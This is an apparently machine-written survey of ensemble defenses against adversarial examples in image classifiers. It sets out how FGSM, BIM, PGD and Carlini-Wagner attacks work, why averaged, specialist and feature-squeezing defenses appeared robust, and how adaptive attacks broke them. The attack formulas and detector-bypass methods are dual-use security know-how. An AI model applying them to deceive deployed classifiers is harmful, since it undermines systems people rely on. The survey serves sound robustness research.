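# Ensemble defenses against adversarial examples: why they looked robust and how they were broken

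## Adversarial examples, and why combining models seemed to help

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. The inputs are usually images, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called its members, that together give one prediction. From 2017 on, many researchers proposed ensembles as a defense, reasoning that a change tuned to fool one member should not fool the others. Most of these defenses looked robust in their first evaluations, but stronger attacks later broke them.

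The term "adversarial examples" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that a leading image classifier labelled correctly and altered them imperceptibly until it labelled every one an ostrich. Random noise is far less effective. In the paper's tests on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Most work on ensemble defenses uses MNIST or CIFAR-10, a harder set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck.

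### Budgets, attackers and robust accuracy

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the usual formal definition in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to x and for which f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

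Researchers most commonly measure how close an adversarial example is to the original image with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The evaluator caps this change at a perturbation budget, ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, common budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, where the digits are nearly pure black and white, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so evaluators run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. If the attack misses an adversarial example, the count is too high, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A high figure can therefore mean a strong defense or a weak attack, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*.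 The standard remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the public ranking RobustBench runs on every model.

The error can be very large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions a defense by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. The evaluation had used only a weak attack. At any ε above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat gray, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

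Results also depend on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including any defense built into it, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, though often able to send queries and read the answers. Black-box attacks are more practical, but researchers test against white-box attackers to find the worst case, and because a defense that works only while it stays secret is hard to rely on.

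### How attackers find the perturbation

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network's output for x is far from the correct label y. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The simplest way is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

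x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss. The whole computation takes one backward pass.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such tiny changes can add up to a wrong label. The model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. For a fixed ε, the effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to apply to them too. At ε = 0.25, their attack made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an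 average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

One large step relies on the gradient at x being a good guide across the whole budget. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

x₀ = x,  xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵢ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value or left the valid range. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget:

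x₀ = x + δ₀,  xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵢ, y)))

The random initial perturbation is δ₀, and Π projects the result back onto the allowed inputs, which for the ℓ∞ norm is again clipping. The random start lets an evaluator repeat the attack from many places and keep the worst outcome. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so their evidence doesn't cover defenses that damage the gradients.

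Adversarial training, the main alternative to ensembles, puts the attack inside the training loop: the model learns from adversarial examples that the trainer generates against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem in two layers,

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 their network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, so the choice of attack alone was worth ten points. Robustness had a price too. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

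Some defenses raise measured robust accuracy without removing the adversarial examples. Under gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist nearby, but the model's gradients no longer point towards them, so FGSM and PGD fail to find them. (A 2018 paper classified the causes and called them obfuscated gradients.) An attacker can instead train a substitute model to imitate the target and follow the substitute's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), a model hardened against perturbations of 0.15 still misclassified up to 71.25% of the examples made on a substitute. Hardening at 0.3 stopped that attack, so the defense was not purely gradient masking at every strength.

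### Three ways to combine members

Most classifiers produce a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities. An ensemble can average its members' probabilities and choose the class with the highest average, or it can average the logits before converting them. It can also let each member cast one vote for its top class.

The rules can give different answers, which matters under attack. Suppose three members classify a picture of a 4. Two give the 4 a probability of 0.6 and the 9 a probability of 0.4. The third, which the attacker has fooled, gives the 9 a probability of 0.99. A majority vote returns the 4. Averaging probabilities returns the 9 with a probability of about 0.60, and averaging logits raises that to about 0.78. Fooled networks tend to be very confident, so one of them can shift an average a lot. A vote limits the influence of any single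 member, but its output jumps from one label to another, so it has no useful gradient. A gradient attack therefore needs a smooth approximation of the vote, and an evaluator who omits one may mistake the missing gradient for robustness.

### The argument from independent errors

The statistical case for ensembles is older than adversarial examples. Dietterich's *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (2000) requires members to be accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning that they err on different inputs. Voting among three identical classifiers gains nothing because they all make the same errors, but if the classifiers' errors are uncorrelated, two can be right and outvote the third when it is wrong.

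Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to adversarial attacks in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*. They observed that a perturbation that misleads one network does not necessarily mislead others trained for the same task, and that most of their classifiers stayed accurate on perturbed images when the perturbation budget was small. An ensemble also tends to improve accuracy on unaltered images, whereas adversarial training lowers it. Ensembles need more computation and memory, but they were attractive to anyone who needed a classifier to stay accurate in ordinary use.

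The arithmetic behind the hope is simple. Let an ensemble have ten members, and let a perturbation fool each of them with probability 0.3, independently of the rest. For a wrong majority it must fool at least six:

P = Σ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.047

C(10, k) counts the ways of choosing which k members fail. If the members fail independently, an attack that fools a single network 30% of the time fools a majority of the ten about 4.7% of the time. Another 10.3% of cases are five-five ties, so the tie-breaking rule matters. With 21 members, the 4.7% figure drops to 2.6%. But if the ten members' errors coincide exactly, the attack succeeds 30% of the time, as it does against one network.

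Partial overlap is closer to reality. Suppose the perturbation fools all ten members together on a fifth of the images, and fools each member independently with probability 0.125 on the rest. Each member still fails 30% of the time overall, but the majority vote now fails about 20% of the time. Adding members that share the same errors will not lower that rate below 20%, because they all fail together on a fifth of the images.

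Voting also makes matters worse when members fail more than half the time. If a perturbation fools each of ten members with probability 0.9, it fools a majority of them 99.8% of the time, even if their errors are independent. The favorable numbers therefore rest on the assumptions that errors under attack are nearly independent and that the attacker cannot target all the members at once.

### Transfer

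Transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, undermines the assumption that models fail independently. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer from the start, between networks of different designs and even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Examples made for one small network fooled a similar one 20.3% of the time, while the rate in the reverse direction was 6.6%. Larger random noise fooled neither network.

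Rates like these may overstate how well a vote would work, because Szegedy and colleagues had searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the source network. Such a perturbation barely crosses the network's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far apart the boundaries of different models lie in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. On MNIST, in an adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 away from the image (in Euclidean distance), and the gap between it and a second network's boundary was only 0.32. An attacker who goes slightly past the first boundary will usually cross both, and the experiment allowed perturbations of up to 5.

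They also counted how many mutually perpendicular directions would fool a network on a single image. For one pair of simple networks, an average of about 44 directions fooled the source, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition, only about 2 out of 15 directions fooled both, but random perturbations from the space spanned by the attack directions still fooled the target 63% of the time.

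Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to the near-linear behavior of networks. They argue that models trained on the same task with similar data end up with similar effective weights, so one perturbation aligns with all of them. This would also explain why models often agree on the wrong answer. When a deep network and a much simpler classifier both failed on an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This hurts an ensemble in two ways, because one perturbation can fool several members and their votes then tend to concentrate on one of the nine wrong digits.

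Transfer makes many black-box attacks possible. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used 800 queries to each victim to train substitute models whose adversarial examples fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. But *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Tramèr and colleagues also built a variant of MNIST on which examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, although both kinds were vulnerable to direct attack. Researchers could therefore still hope that suitably different ensemble members would share few weaknesses.

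### Attacking every member at once

Even when members share no weaknesses, using 0.3 in the calculation above still assumes that the perturbation is chosen without regard to the ensemble and happens to fool some members. This second assumption is harder to defend, because an attacker who knows about the ensemble chooses the perturbation to make them fail together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked several models jointly to produce examples that transfer to an unseen one. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) does the same by averaging the logits of four networks, which is exactly how an ensemble defense may combine its own members. A white-box attacker has the members' weights and can run PGD on their averaged output as if it came from one large network.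 With ten members, this takes roughly ten times as much computation as attacking one.

A small example shows that one assumption can hold without the other. Suppose one linear classifier uses only the left half of an image and a second uses only the right half. An FGSM perturbation made for the first changes nothing on the right, so it never transfers to the second, and the pair is as diverse as two models can be. But the ℓ∞ budget applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can perturb both halves at full strength in the same image and harm each classifier as much as by attacking it alone. This kind of diversity protects only against an attacker who targets a single member. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve networks both ways, targeting one member and then the whole ensemble, and found little resistance to either attack.

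## Averaging independently trained networks, 2014 to 2017

Goodfellow and colleagues built their ensemble to rule out the explanation that adversarial examples exploit quirks each network acquires from the random choices in its training. If so, averaging many networks should cancel out the quirks, and the adversarial examples should stop working.

The ensemble consisted of twelve maxout networks, each trained on MNIST with a different random seed. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. The seed determined the starting weights, the batches of training images and the units disabled by dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step to prevent overfitting.

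They then ran FGSM at ε = 0.25 against the whole ensemble, which misclassified 91.1% of the images. When they designed the perturbation against only one member, the ensemble misclassified 87.9%. A single maxout network had misclassified 89.4% at the same ε, and random guessing among ten digits would misclassify 90%. Averaging twelve networks therefore lowered the error by 1.5 percentage points when the attacker used only one of them, and did not lower it when the attacker used all twelve.

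The 87.9% figure mostly measures transfer. The attack used only one of the twelve networks, so the other eleven could have outweighed it in the average. On most images they did not, because the perturbation made them misclassify the image too. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that averaging gives only limited resistance, and wrote more bluntly in their summary, "Ensembles are not resistant to adversarial examples."

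### Why the twelve networks failed together

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the failure to near-linear behavior, which they also consider the cause of transfer. They argue that all twelve networks resemble the same linear classifier, the one that the training data would produce.

A little notation makes the consequence clear. Write the score that member i gives to a class as g(x) + qᵢ(x), where g is the part that all members share and qᵢ is that member's quirk. The average over twelve members is

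g(x) + (1/12) Σᵢ qᵢ(x).

If the quirks are independent and average to zero, the second term is typically 1/√12, or about 0.29, times the size of a single quirk, while the shared part stays the same size. Averaging can therefore remove only the weaknesses that come from the quirks, and an error of 91.1% suggests that few of the weaknesses did.

Two further observations support this account. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches instead of isolated points. To fool a second network, a perturbation therefore only has to be large enough and point in a direction that raises that network's loss. They also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored template and so is far from linear. When it and a maxout network both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose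 the same wrong digit 54.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a linear classifier and the maxout network. Chance agreement among nine wrong digits would be about 11%, and Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the RBF network's higher agreement to a linear component in its behavior. They grant that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

Liu and colleagues found that one part of the explanation fails on larger networks. They compared five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, yet adversarial examples still transferred between the networks. On the image the researchers plotted, the decision boundaries lay close together, so an attacker who moved far enough in one network's gradient direction left the correct region of all five. But adversarial examples with very small distortions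 usually fooled only the network they were made for.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) acknowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no agreed explanation for why adversarial examples exist. They propose superposition as a possible cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can add up many of these small effects.

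In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from different random seeds on an artificial task. When the input features were independent of one another, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the features were strongly correlated, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. These transfer rates come from the artificial task, but image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds also arranged their classes similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. If the data largely determine the arrangement, changing only the seed does little to stop attacks from transferring between ensemble members.

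### Ten-member ensembles as a defense

In 2017, Strauss and colleagues at ETAS, a company in the Bosch group, returned to plain averaging as a defense for the cameras of self-driving cars. They averaged the output probabilities of ten ordinary networks. They presented their paper as the first to consider ensembles as a sole defense, although the 2014 experiment had already tested that. They knew that He, Wei and colleagues had shown in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that a more elaborate design, an ensemble of specialist networks, failed.

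They varied the members in four ways, always starting from random weights. The first changed nothing else. The second also changed the architecture slightly, for instance by adding filters or a convolutional layer. The third was bagging, which trains each member on its own random sample of the training set. Each sample contains m images drawn with replacement from the m training images, so some images appear several times and others never. A given image is left out with probability (1 − 1/m)ᵐ, which is close to 1/e, or 36.8%, so each member sees about 63.2% of the images. The fourth added a little random noise to the training images.

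The attacker in these experiments knew every weight. Strauss and colleagues ran FGSM with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and BIM with smaller budgets of 0.2 and 0.02. They followed one of two gradients:

one member: ∇ₓ J(θᵢ, x, y)

average: (1/10) Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(θᵢ, x, y)

They recognized that the first gradient is the wrong one for an ensemble, but included it to see whether an attack on one member would mislead the rest. The table gives the accuracy that remained when the members differed only in their random initialization.

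| Data and attack | Single network | Ensemble, attacked through one member | Ensemble, attacked through the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 37.9% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| MNIST, BIM | 9.1% | 65.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

The ensembles beat the single network in every row. They were also more accurate on unaltered images, with 84.5% correct on CIFAR-10 against 79.8% for the single network.

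Of the four ways to vary the members, using slightly different architectures made almost no difference, and the resulting CIFAR-10 ensemble kept 52.6% accuracy against BIM examples computed from one member. Bagging raised this to 56.2%. Training noise gave the best result, 67.4%, but much of that gain had little to do with combining models, because noise also raised a single network's accuracy from 11.9% to 30.8%. Noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, and the ten noise-trained networks together classified only 76.9% of them correctly, fewer than one ordinary network did.

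### An attack on ten members that did worse than an attack on one

In the FGSM rows, an attacker who uses all ten members does more damage than one who uses a single member, as one would expect. In the BIM rows, the attacker who uses a single member does more damage, for all four kinds of ensemble and on both datasets.

This result must partly reflect a weak attack. Both attackers have the same budget, so one who knows all ten members could submit the perturbation computed from a single member. The best attack on the ensemble must then do at least as much damage as that one. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient left 68.3% of the images correctly classified, while the single gradient left 52.3%. The average-gradient attack therefore missed existing adversarial examples on at least 16% of the test images, or about 1,600 of 10,000. On MNIST it missed them on at least 23.6%. The CIFAR-10 ensemble's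 robust accuracy at this budget is at most 52.3%, and probably lower, because the single-gradient attack ignored nine members. Evaluators later treated such a result, where an attack that uses more information does less damage, as a routine warning that the attack has failed.

Strauss and colleagues called the result surprising and suggested that the members' gradients might point towards different maxima of the loss and interfere with one another in the later steps of the attack. In *MORA* (2022), Yu, Gao and Xu gave conflicting gradients as one of two reasons why standard attacks overestimate the robustness of ensembles.

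The step sizes may explain how such blocking could do so much harm, though the paper doesn't test this interpretation. BIM took eight steps of 0.0025 on CIFAR-10, which add up to exactly the budget of 0.02, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if all eight steps went the same way. One reversed step leaves it at three quarters of the budget, two leave it at half, and four return it to its starting value. The sign function makes reversals more likely when members disagree. Suppose two members' gradients at a pixel are +3 and −2. The average is only slightly positive, but the pixel still moves up by a full step. If the gradients at the next step are +1 and −2, the average is negative and the pixel moves back down by a full step. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't reverse itself, which would explain why its results came out in the expected order.

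Saturated outputs are another candidate, again as an interpretation. With two classes, the gradient of a member's loss is

∇J = (1 − p) · ∇(z_wrong − z_true),

where p is the probability that the member gives the true class and the z terms are its logits. A member that is still right with p = 0.999 has a factor of 0.001, while a member that the attack has already fooled, with p = 0.01, has a factor of 0.99. If their logits are about equally sensitive to the pixels, the fooled member counts 990 times as much in the average. The attack then spends its remaining steps on members that are already wrong and has little guidance on how to fool the others.

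Strauss and colleagues' choice of average makes this worse. An attacker who wants to fool the ensemble would follow the gradient of the ensemble's own loss, −log((1/10) Σᵢ pᵢ), which works out as

Σᵢ (pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ) · ∇Jᵢ.

This formula gives more weight to members that still favor the true class. In the example, it cuts the imbalance from 990 to about 10. But saturation cannot be the whole explanation, because the individual networks did not saturate enough to stop BIM, which cut their accuracy to 11.9%. It could matter that some members saturate while others don't.

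In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) cited Strauss and colleagues' proposal and tested an ensemble of two ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with attacks of increasing length. After 5 steps of PGD, the pair kept 52% accuracy and a single network 29%. The figures were 38% and 9% after 20 steps, and 2% and 4% after 500. The pair's advantage had come entirely from stopping the attack early. The networks differed from those in the 2017 ensemble and the perturbation budget was larger, so 2% isn't a corrected score for that ensemble, but eight steps were evidently far too few to measure the robustness of a plain average.

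In these results too, an attacker with no access to the ensemble did better than one with full access. Adversarial examples made on two unrelated networks reduced the pair's accuracy to 22%, while 20 steps of PGD on the pair's own weights reduced it only to 38%.

The evidence on saturation is weaker. Grefenstette and colleagues worried that converting each member's logits to probabilities before averaging might hide the gradients, so they also tried averaging the logits. This lowered accuracy under their strongest attack only from 49.7% to 48.7%. But they ran this check on four adversarially trained networks, which may saturate less than ordinary ones. In the 2014 experiments, an adversarially trained network had an average confidence of 81.4% in its mistakes, compared with 97.6% for an ordinary network.

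### Why the two studies disagreed

Both groups used MNIST, so the choice of data doesn't explain their opposite conclusions. Under FGSM aimed at the whole ensemble, the twelve maxout networks kept 8.9% accuracy at ε = 0.25, while Strauss and colleagues' ten networks kept 45.2% at ε = 0.3. The ensemble that kept more accuracy faced the larger perturbation budget, so the budget doesn't explain the MNIST results in any simple way.

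Part of the gap already existed between single networks. Under FGSM, a single maxout network kept 10.6% accuracy, while one of Strauss and colleagues' convolutional networks kept 37.9%. The convolutional network's apparent strength was mostly due to the weakness of FGSM. BIM reduced the same convolutional networks to 9.1% at ε = 0.2, and every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.3. Their true robust accuracy at 0.3 was therefore at most 9.1%, and FGSM had overstated it by at least 28.8 points. The one-step attack happened to work much better against the maxout networks.

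The 2014 test could not have detected a modest benefit. At ε = 0.25, almost nine in ten images fooled a single member, and combining members cannot help much when most of them are wrong. An ensemble might have done better at a smaller budget, where Liu and colleagues' results suggest that fewer perturbations transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked only a single network on CIFAR-10, so they had no ensemble result on photographs.

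The benefit of averaging depends on how closely the members' gradients agree. If they all point the same way, as the linear explanation implies, a perturbation against the average raises each member's loss as much as a direct attack would. If ten gradients of equal size are instead perpendicular, with their values scattered randomly over the same pixels, a single sign step along their average raises each member's loss by about 1/√10, or 32%, of what a direct attack on that member would achieve. This rough estimate holds only while the loss is close to linear, but it suggests that averaging could help against a single-step attack. The FGSM results on CIFAR-10 fit something between these two cases. The ensemble was more accurate than a single network (33.0% against 17.8%) but still misclassified two thirds of the images.

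Attacks on one member also transferred to the ensemble at sharply different rates in the studies. In 2014 the ensemble's error was almost as high as the attacked member's. In 2017, BIM made a single CIFAR-10 network wrong on 88.1% of images, but the same attack computed on one member made the ensemble wrong on only 47.7%. Later measurements also vary. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports weak transfer between ordinarily trained classifiers, whereas *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between close relatives, such as a smaller and a larger version of one architecture.

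In 2016, before Strauss and colleagues' paper, Liu and colleagues published an attack that used every member of an ensemble. They optimized perturbations against the averaged probabilities of four ImageNet networks for 100 steps, by which point the loss had stopped improving. All four networks then misclassified every one of the 100 test images, even though their gradients were nearly perpendicular. The distortions were much larger than Strauss and colleagues allowed. A typical change was about 17 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, compared with a maximum of about 5 for BIM on CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't show whether the attack would have worked at the smaller budget. When Liu and colleagues used a one-step attack on the same kind of ensemble, it failed on some images, and they suspected that the perpendicular gradients were the cause.

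The two groups also set different standards. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging eliminates adversarial examples and found that it does not. Strauss and colleagues wanted an ensemble that was more robust than a single network without losing accuracy on unperturbed inputs. They reported that, for small perturbations, they could find no attack that made most members inaccurate, but they counted a classifier as accurate if it did better than random guessing. With ten classes, a member could get 80% of its answers wrong and still count as accurate.

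They also claimed that their ensembles outperformed adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 under BIM, they reported 71.7% accuracy for the bagged ensemble and 31.1% for an adversarially trained network. They used only the average gradient for this comparison, although attacking through one member's gradient had already reduced the same ensemble's accuracy to 56.2%. The adversarially trained network was also a weak baseline. Against FGSM, the attack it had trained on, it reached 17.8% on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinary network, and on MNIST it did slightly worse than an ordinary network. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same kind of training to cut a maxout network's FGSM error on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%.

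## Combining specialists, input filters and detectors, 2017

Strauss and colleagues averaged networks that all did the same job, but other researchers that year combined parts that did different jobs, hoping that each would catch attacks the others missed. Their systems could also reject an image instead of labeling it, so an attacker had to make the system choose a wrong label without rejecting the image.

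He, Wei, Chen, Carlini and Song tested three such combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses* to find out whether combining weak defenses produces a strong one. The first was a group of specialist networks, each trained on only some of the classes. The second compared a single network's predictions on filtered copies of the same image. The third combined three detectors that nobody had designed to work together.

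### Static and adaptive adversaries

He and colleagues distinguish two attackers, both of whom know the classifier's weights. A static adversary is unaware of the defense and attacks the bare classifier with an existing method. An adaptive adversary also knows the defense and designs the attack to get past it.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to detect adversarial examples. It worked well against static adversaries, but they also tested a "dynamic" adversary that followed the gradients of both the classifier and the detector. At some settings, the dynamic adversary pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30% while the detector did little better than guessing.

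He and colleagues built their attacks on a method that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used to break ten detection schemes. It searches for the image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · P(x′).

The first term is the squared Euclidean (ℓ2) distance from the original image, called the distortion when not squared. P is a penalty that stays high until the attack succeeds. For a target class t it is

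P(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ),

where the Z terms are the logits. The penalty is positive while some other class leads, and it falls as the target pulls ahead. It stops falling once the target leads by κ, so a larger κ produces adversarial examples that the network misclassifies more confidently. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The attacker finds a good value by binary search.

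This method has no distortion budget, so it nearly always succeeds, whereas PGD works within a fixed budget and fails on some images. A better defense against this method therefore shows up as a larger average distortion. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a distortion of 2.8. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so changing each by 0.01 gives about 0.55. He et al. drew 100 test images from each dataset and attacked those that the classifier labeled correctly.

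### A vote among specialists

Abbasi and Gagné (2017) observed in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* that when FGSM changes an image's label, the new label is usually one of a few classes that depend on the true class. They tabulated these confusions for 5,000 adversarial examples, 500 per class, and used the results for each true class to split the ten classes into two subsets. The first contains that class's most frequent wrong labels, added in order of frequency until they cover at least 80% of the errors. The second contains the remaining classes, including the true class.

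The ten rows give 20 subsets of classes, and Abbasi and Gagné trained a specialist network on each. They added a generalist trained on all ten classes and called the ensemble "specialists+1". Suppose FGSM mostly causes 4s to be misclassified as 9s. The row for 4 then yields one specialist that covers 4 but not 9. This specialist cannot output 9, so if a perturbation makes the generalist output 9, the two will disagree, which should expose the attack.

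Each class belongs to exactly one subset in every row, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all 11 do, the system averages their probabilities and usually gets a confident answer. If no class gets all 11 of its possible votes, the system averages all 21 networks. The leading class then has at most ten votes. The eleventh network prefers another class, so it gives the leader a probability of at most 0.5, and the ten networks that do not cover the class give it zero. The leader's confidence is therefore at most

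(10 · 1 + 0.5) / 21 = 0.5.

A rejection threshold of 0.5 catches nearly every disagreement. In *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) later derived a slightly looser bound of 0.5 + 1/(2M) for M networks.

Abbasi and Gagné tested the system with adversarial examples computed on a network outside the 21-network ensemble, so the experiment measured only whether those perturbations would transfer to all the relevant specialists at once. Confidence fell below 0.5 on most of the examples that the ensemble misclassified, but also on some unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

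The bound limits confidence when the networks disagree, but it doesn't show that agreement on a wrong label is hard to produce. He and colleagues attacked the agreement directly. They picked a random target class t for each image and minimized

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ Pⱼ(x′),

where the sum runs over the generalist and every specialist that covers t. The voting rule makes the other ten networks irrelevant. In the example, these include the specialist that covers 4 but not 9, whose dissent was supposed to give the attack away. Its partner covers 9 but not 4, so it cannot give the right answer even on an unaltered 4. The split that was meant to protect 4s thus puts no extra obstacle in the way of a unanimous vote for 9.

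The attack succeeded on every MNIST image tested, but He and colleagues published two different estimates of the distortion it required. A June 2017 preprint gives an average of 2.50, 81% more than for an undefended model. The defense rejects inputs classified with low confidence, but that version of the attack required only that the relevant networks agree on the target and set no minimum for their confidence. The 81% figure also implies a baseline of 1.38, which the preprint reports for an untargeted attack on a different MNIST network. Reaching a chosen class usually takes a larger change than reaching any wrong class, so the comparison probably overstated the benefit of the specialists.

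In the published version, He and colleagues kept only examples that the ensemble misclassified with more than 99.97% confidence, its average on unaltered images. The average distortion rose to 3.87. A targeted attack on a single network, held to that network's own usual confidence, needed 3.65. On this fairer comparison, fooling 21 networks took only 6% more distortion than fooling one. For the 33 images whose random target was a common confusion, the average was 3.06, so the attack needed the least distortion to cause the errors that the specialists were designed to catch. He and colleagues didn't attack the CIFAR-10 version because its networks were too inaccurate to be confident even on unaltered images.

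Abbasi and colleagues reported in 2020 that white-box attacks succeeded much less often against a revised version of their ensemble than against one network or five ordinary ones. They argue that the specialists' gradients point towards different wrong classes, so following the gradient of the ensemble's output creates disagreement. That reasoning applies to an attacker who differentiates the vote's output, but the 2017 attack gave all the relevant networks the same target from the start.

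### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used a single network but ran it on several versions of each image. A "squeezer" is a filter that discards detail the classifier shouldn't need. One kind reduces the color depth. At one bit, it turns every pixel of an MNIST digit black or white, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Another kind, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Reducing the color depth removes small changes to many pixels, while the median filter removes large changes to a few, so each should remove changes that the other misses.

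The detector runs the network on the original image, the color-reduced copy and the smoothed copy, producing three lists of class probabilities. It compares two lists by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities for each class, which gives a score from 0 (identical) to 2 (complete disagreement). The system rejects the image if the largest score exceeds a threshold. Squeezing should hardly affect an ordinary image but should undo many adversarial perturbations and so change the network's answer.

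Xu and colleagues reported detection rates of 98% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 against static adversaries, with false alarms on about 5% of ordinary images. In a companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), they left adaptive attackers to future work and wrote that such adaptation "appears to be non-trivial".

The main obstacle for an adaptive attacker is the rounding in the color-depth filter. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient through the filter is zero. He and colleagues worked around this by leaving the color-reduced copy out of the gradient calculation. They optimized against the original and smoothed copies, checked after every step whether the image also passed the full detector, and restarted from several random points. This relies partly on luck, and BPDA later gave attackers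 a systematic way to handle rounding. The attack found an adversarial example for every image they tried, with these average distortions:

| Dataset | No defense | Color depth alone | Median filter alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

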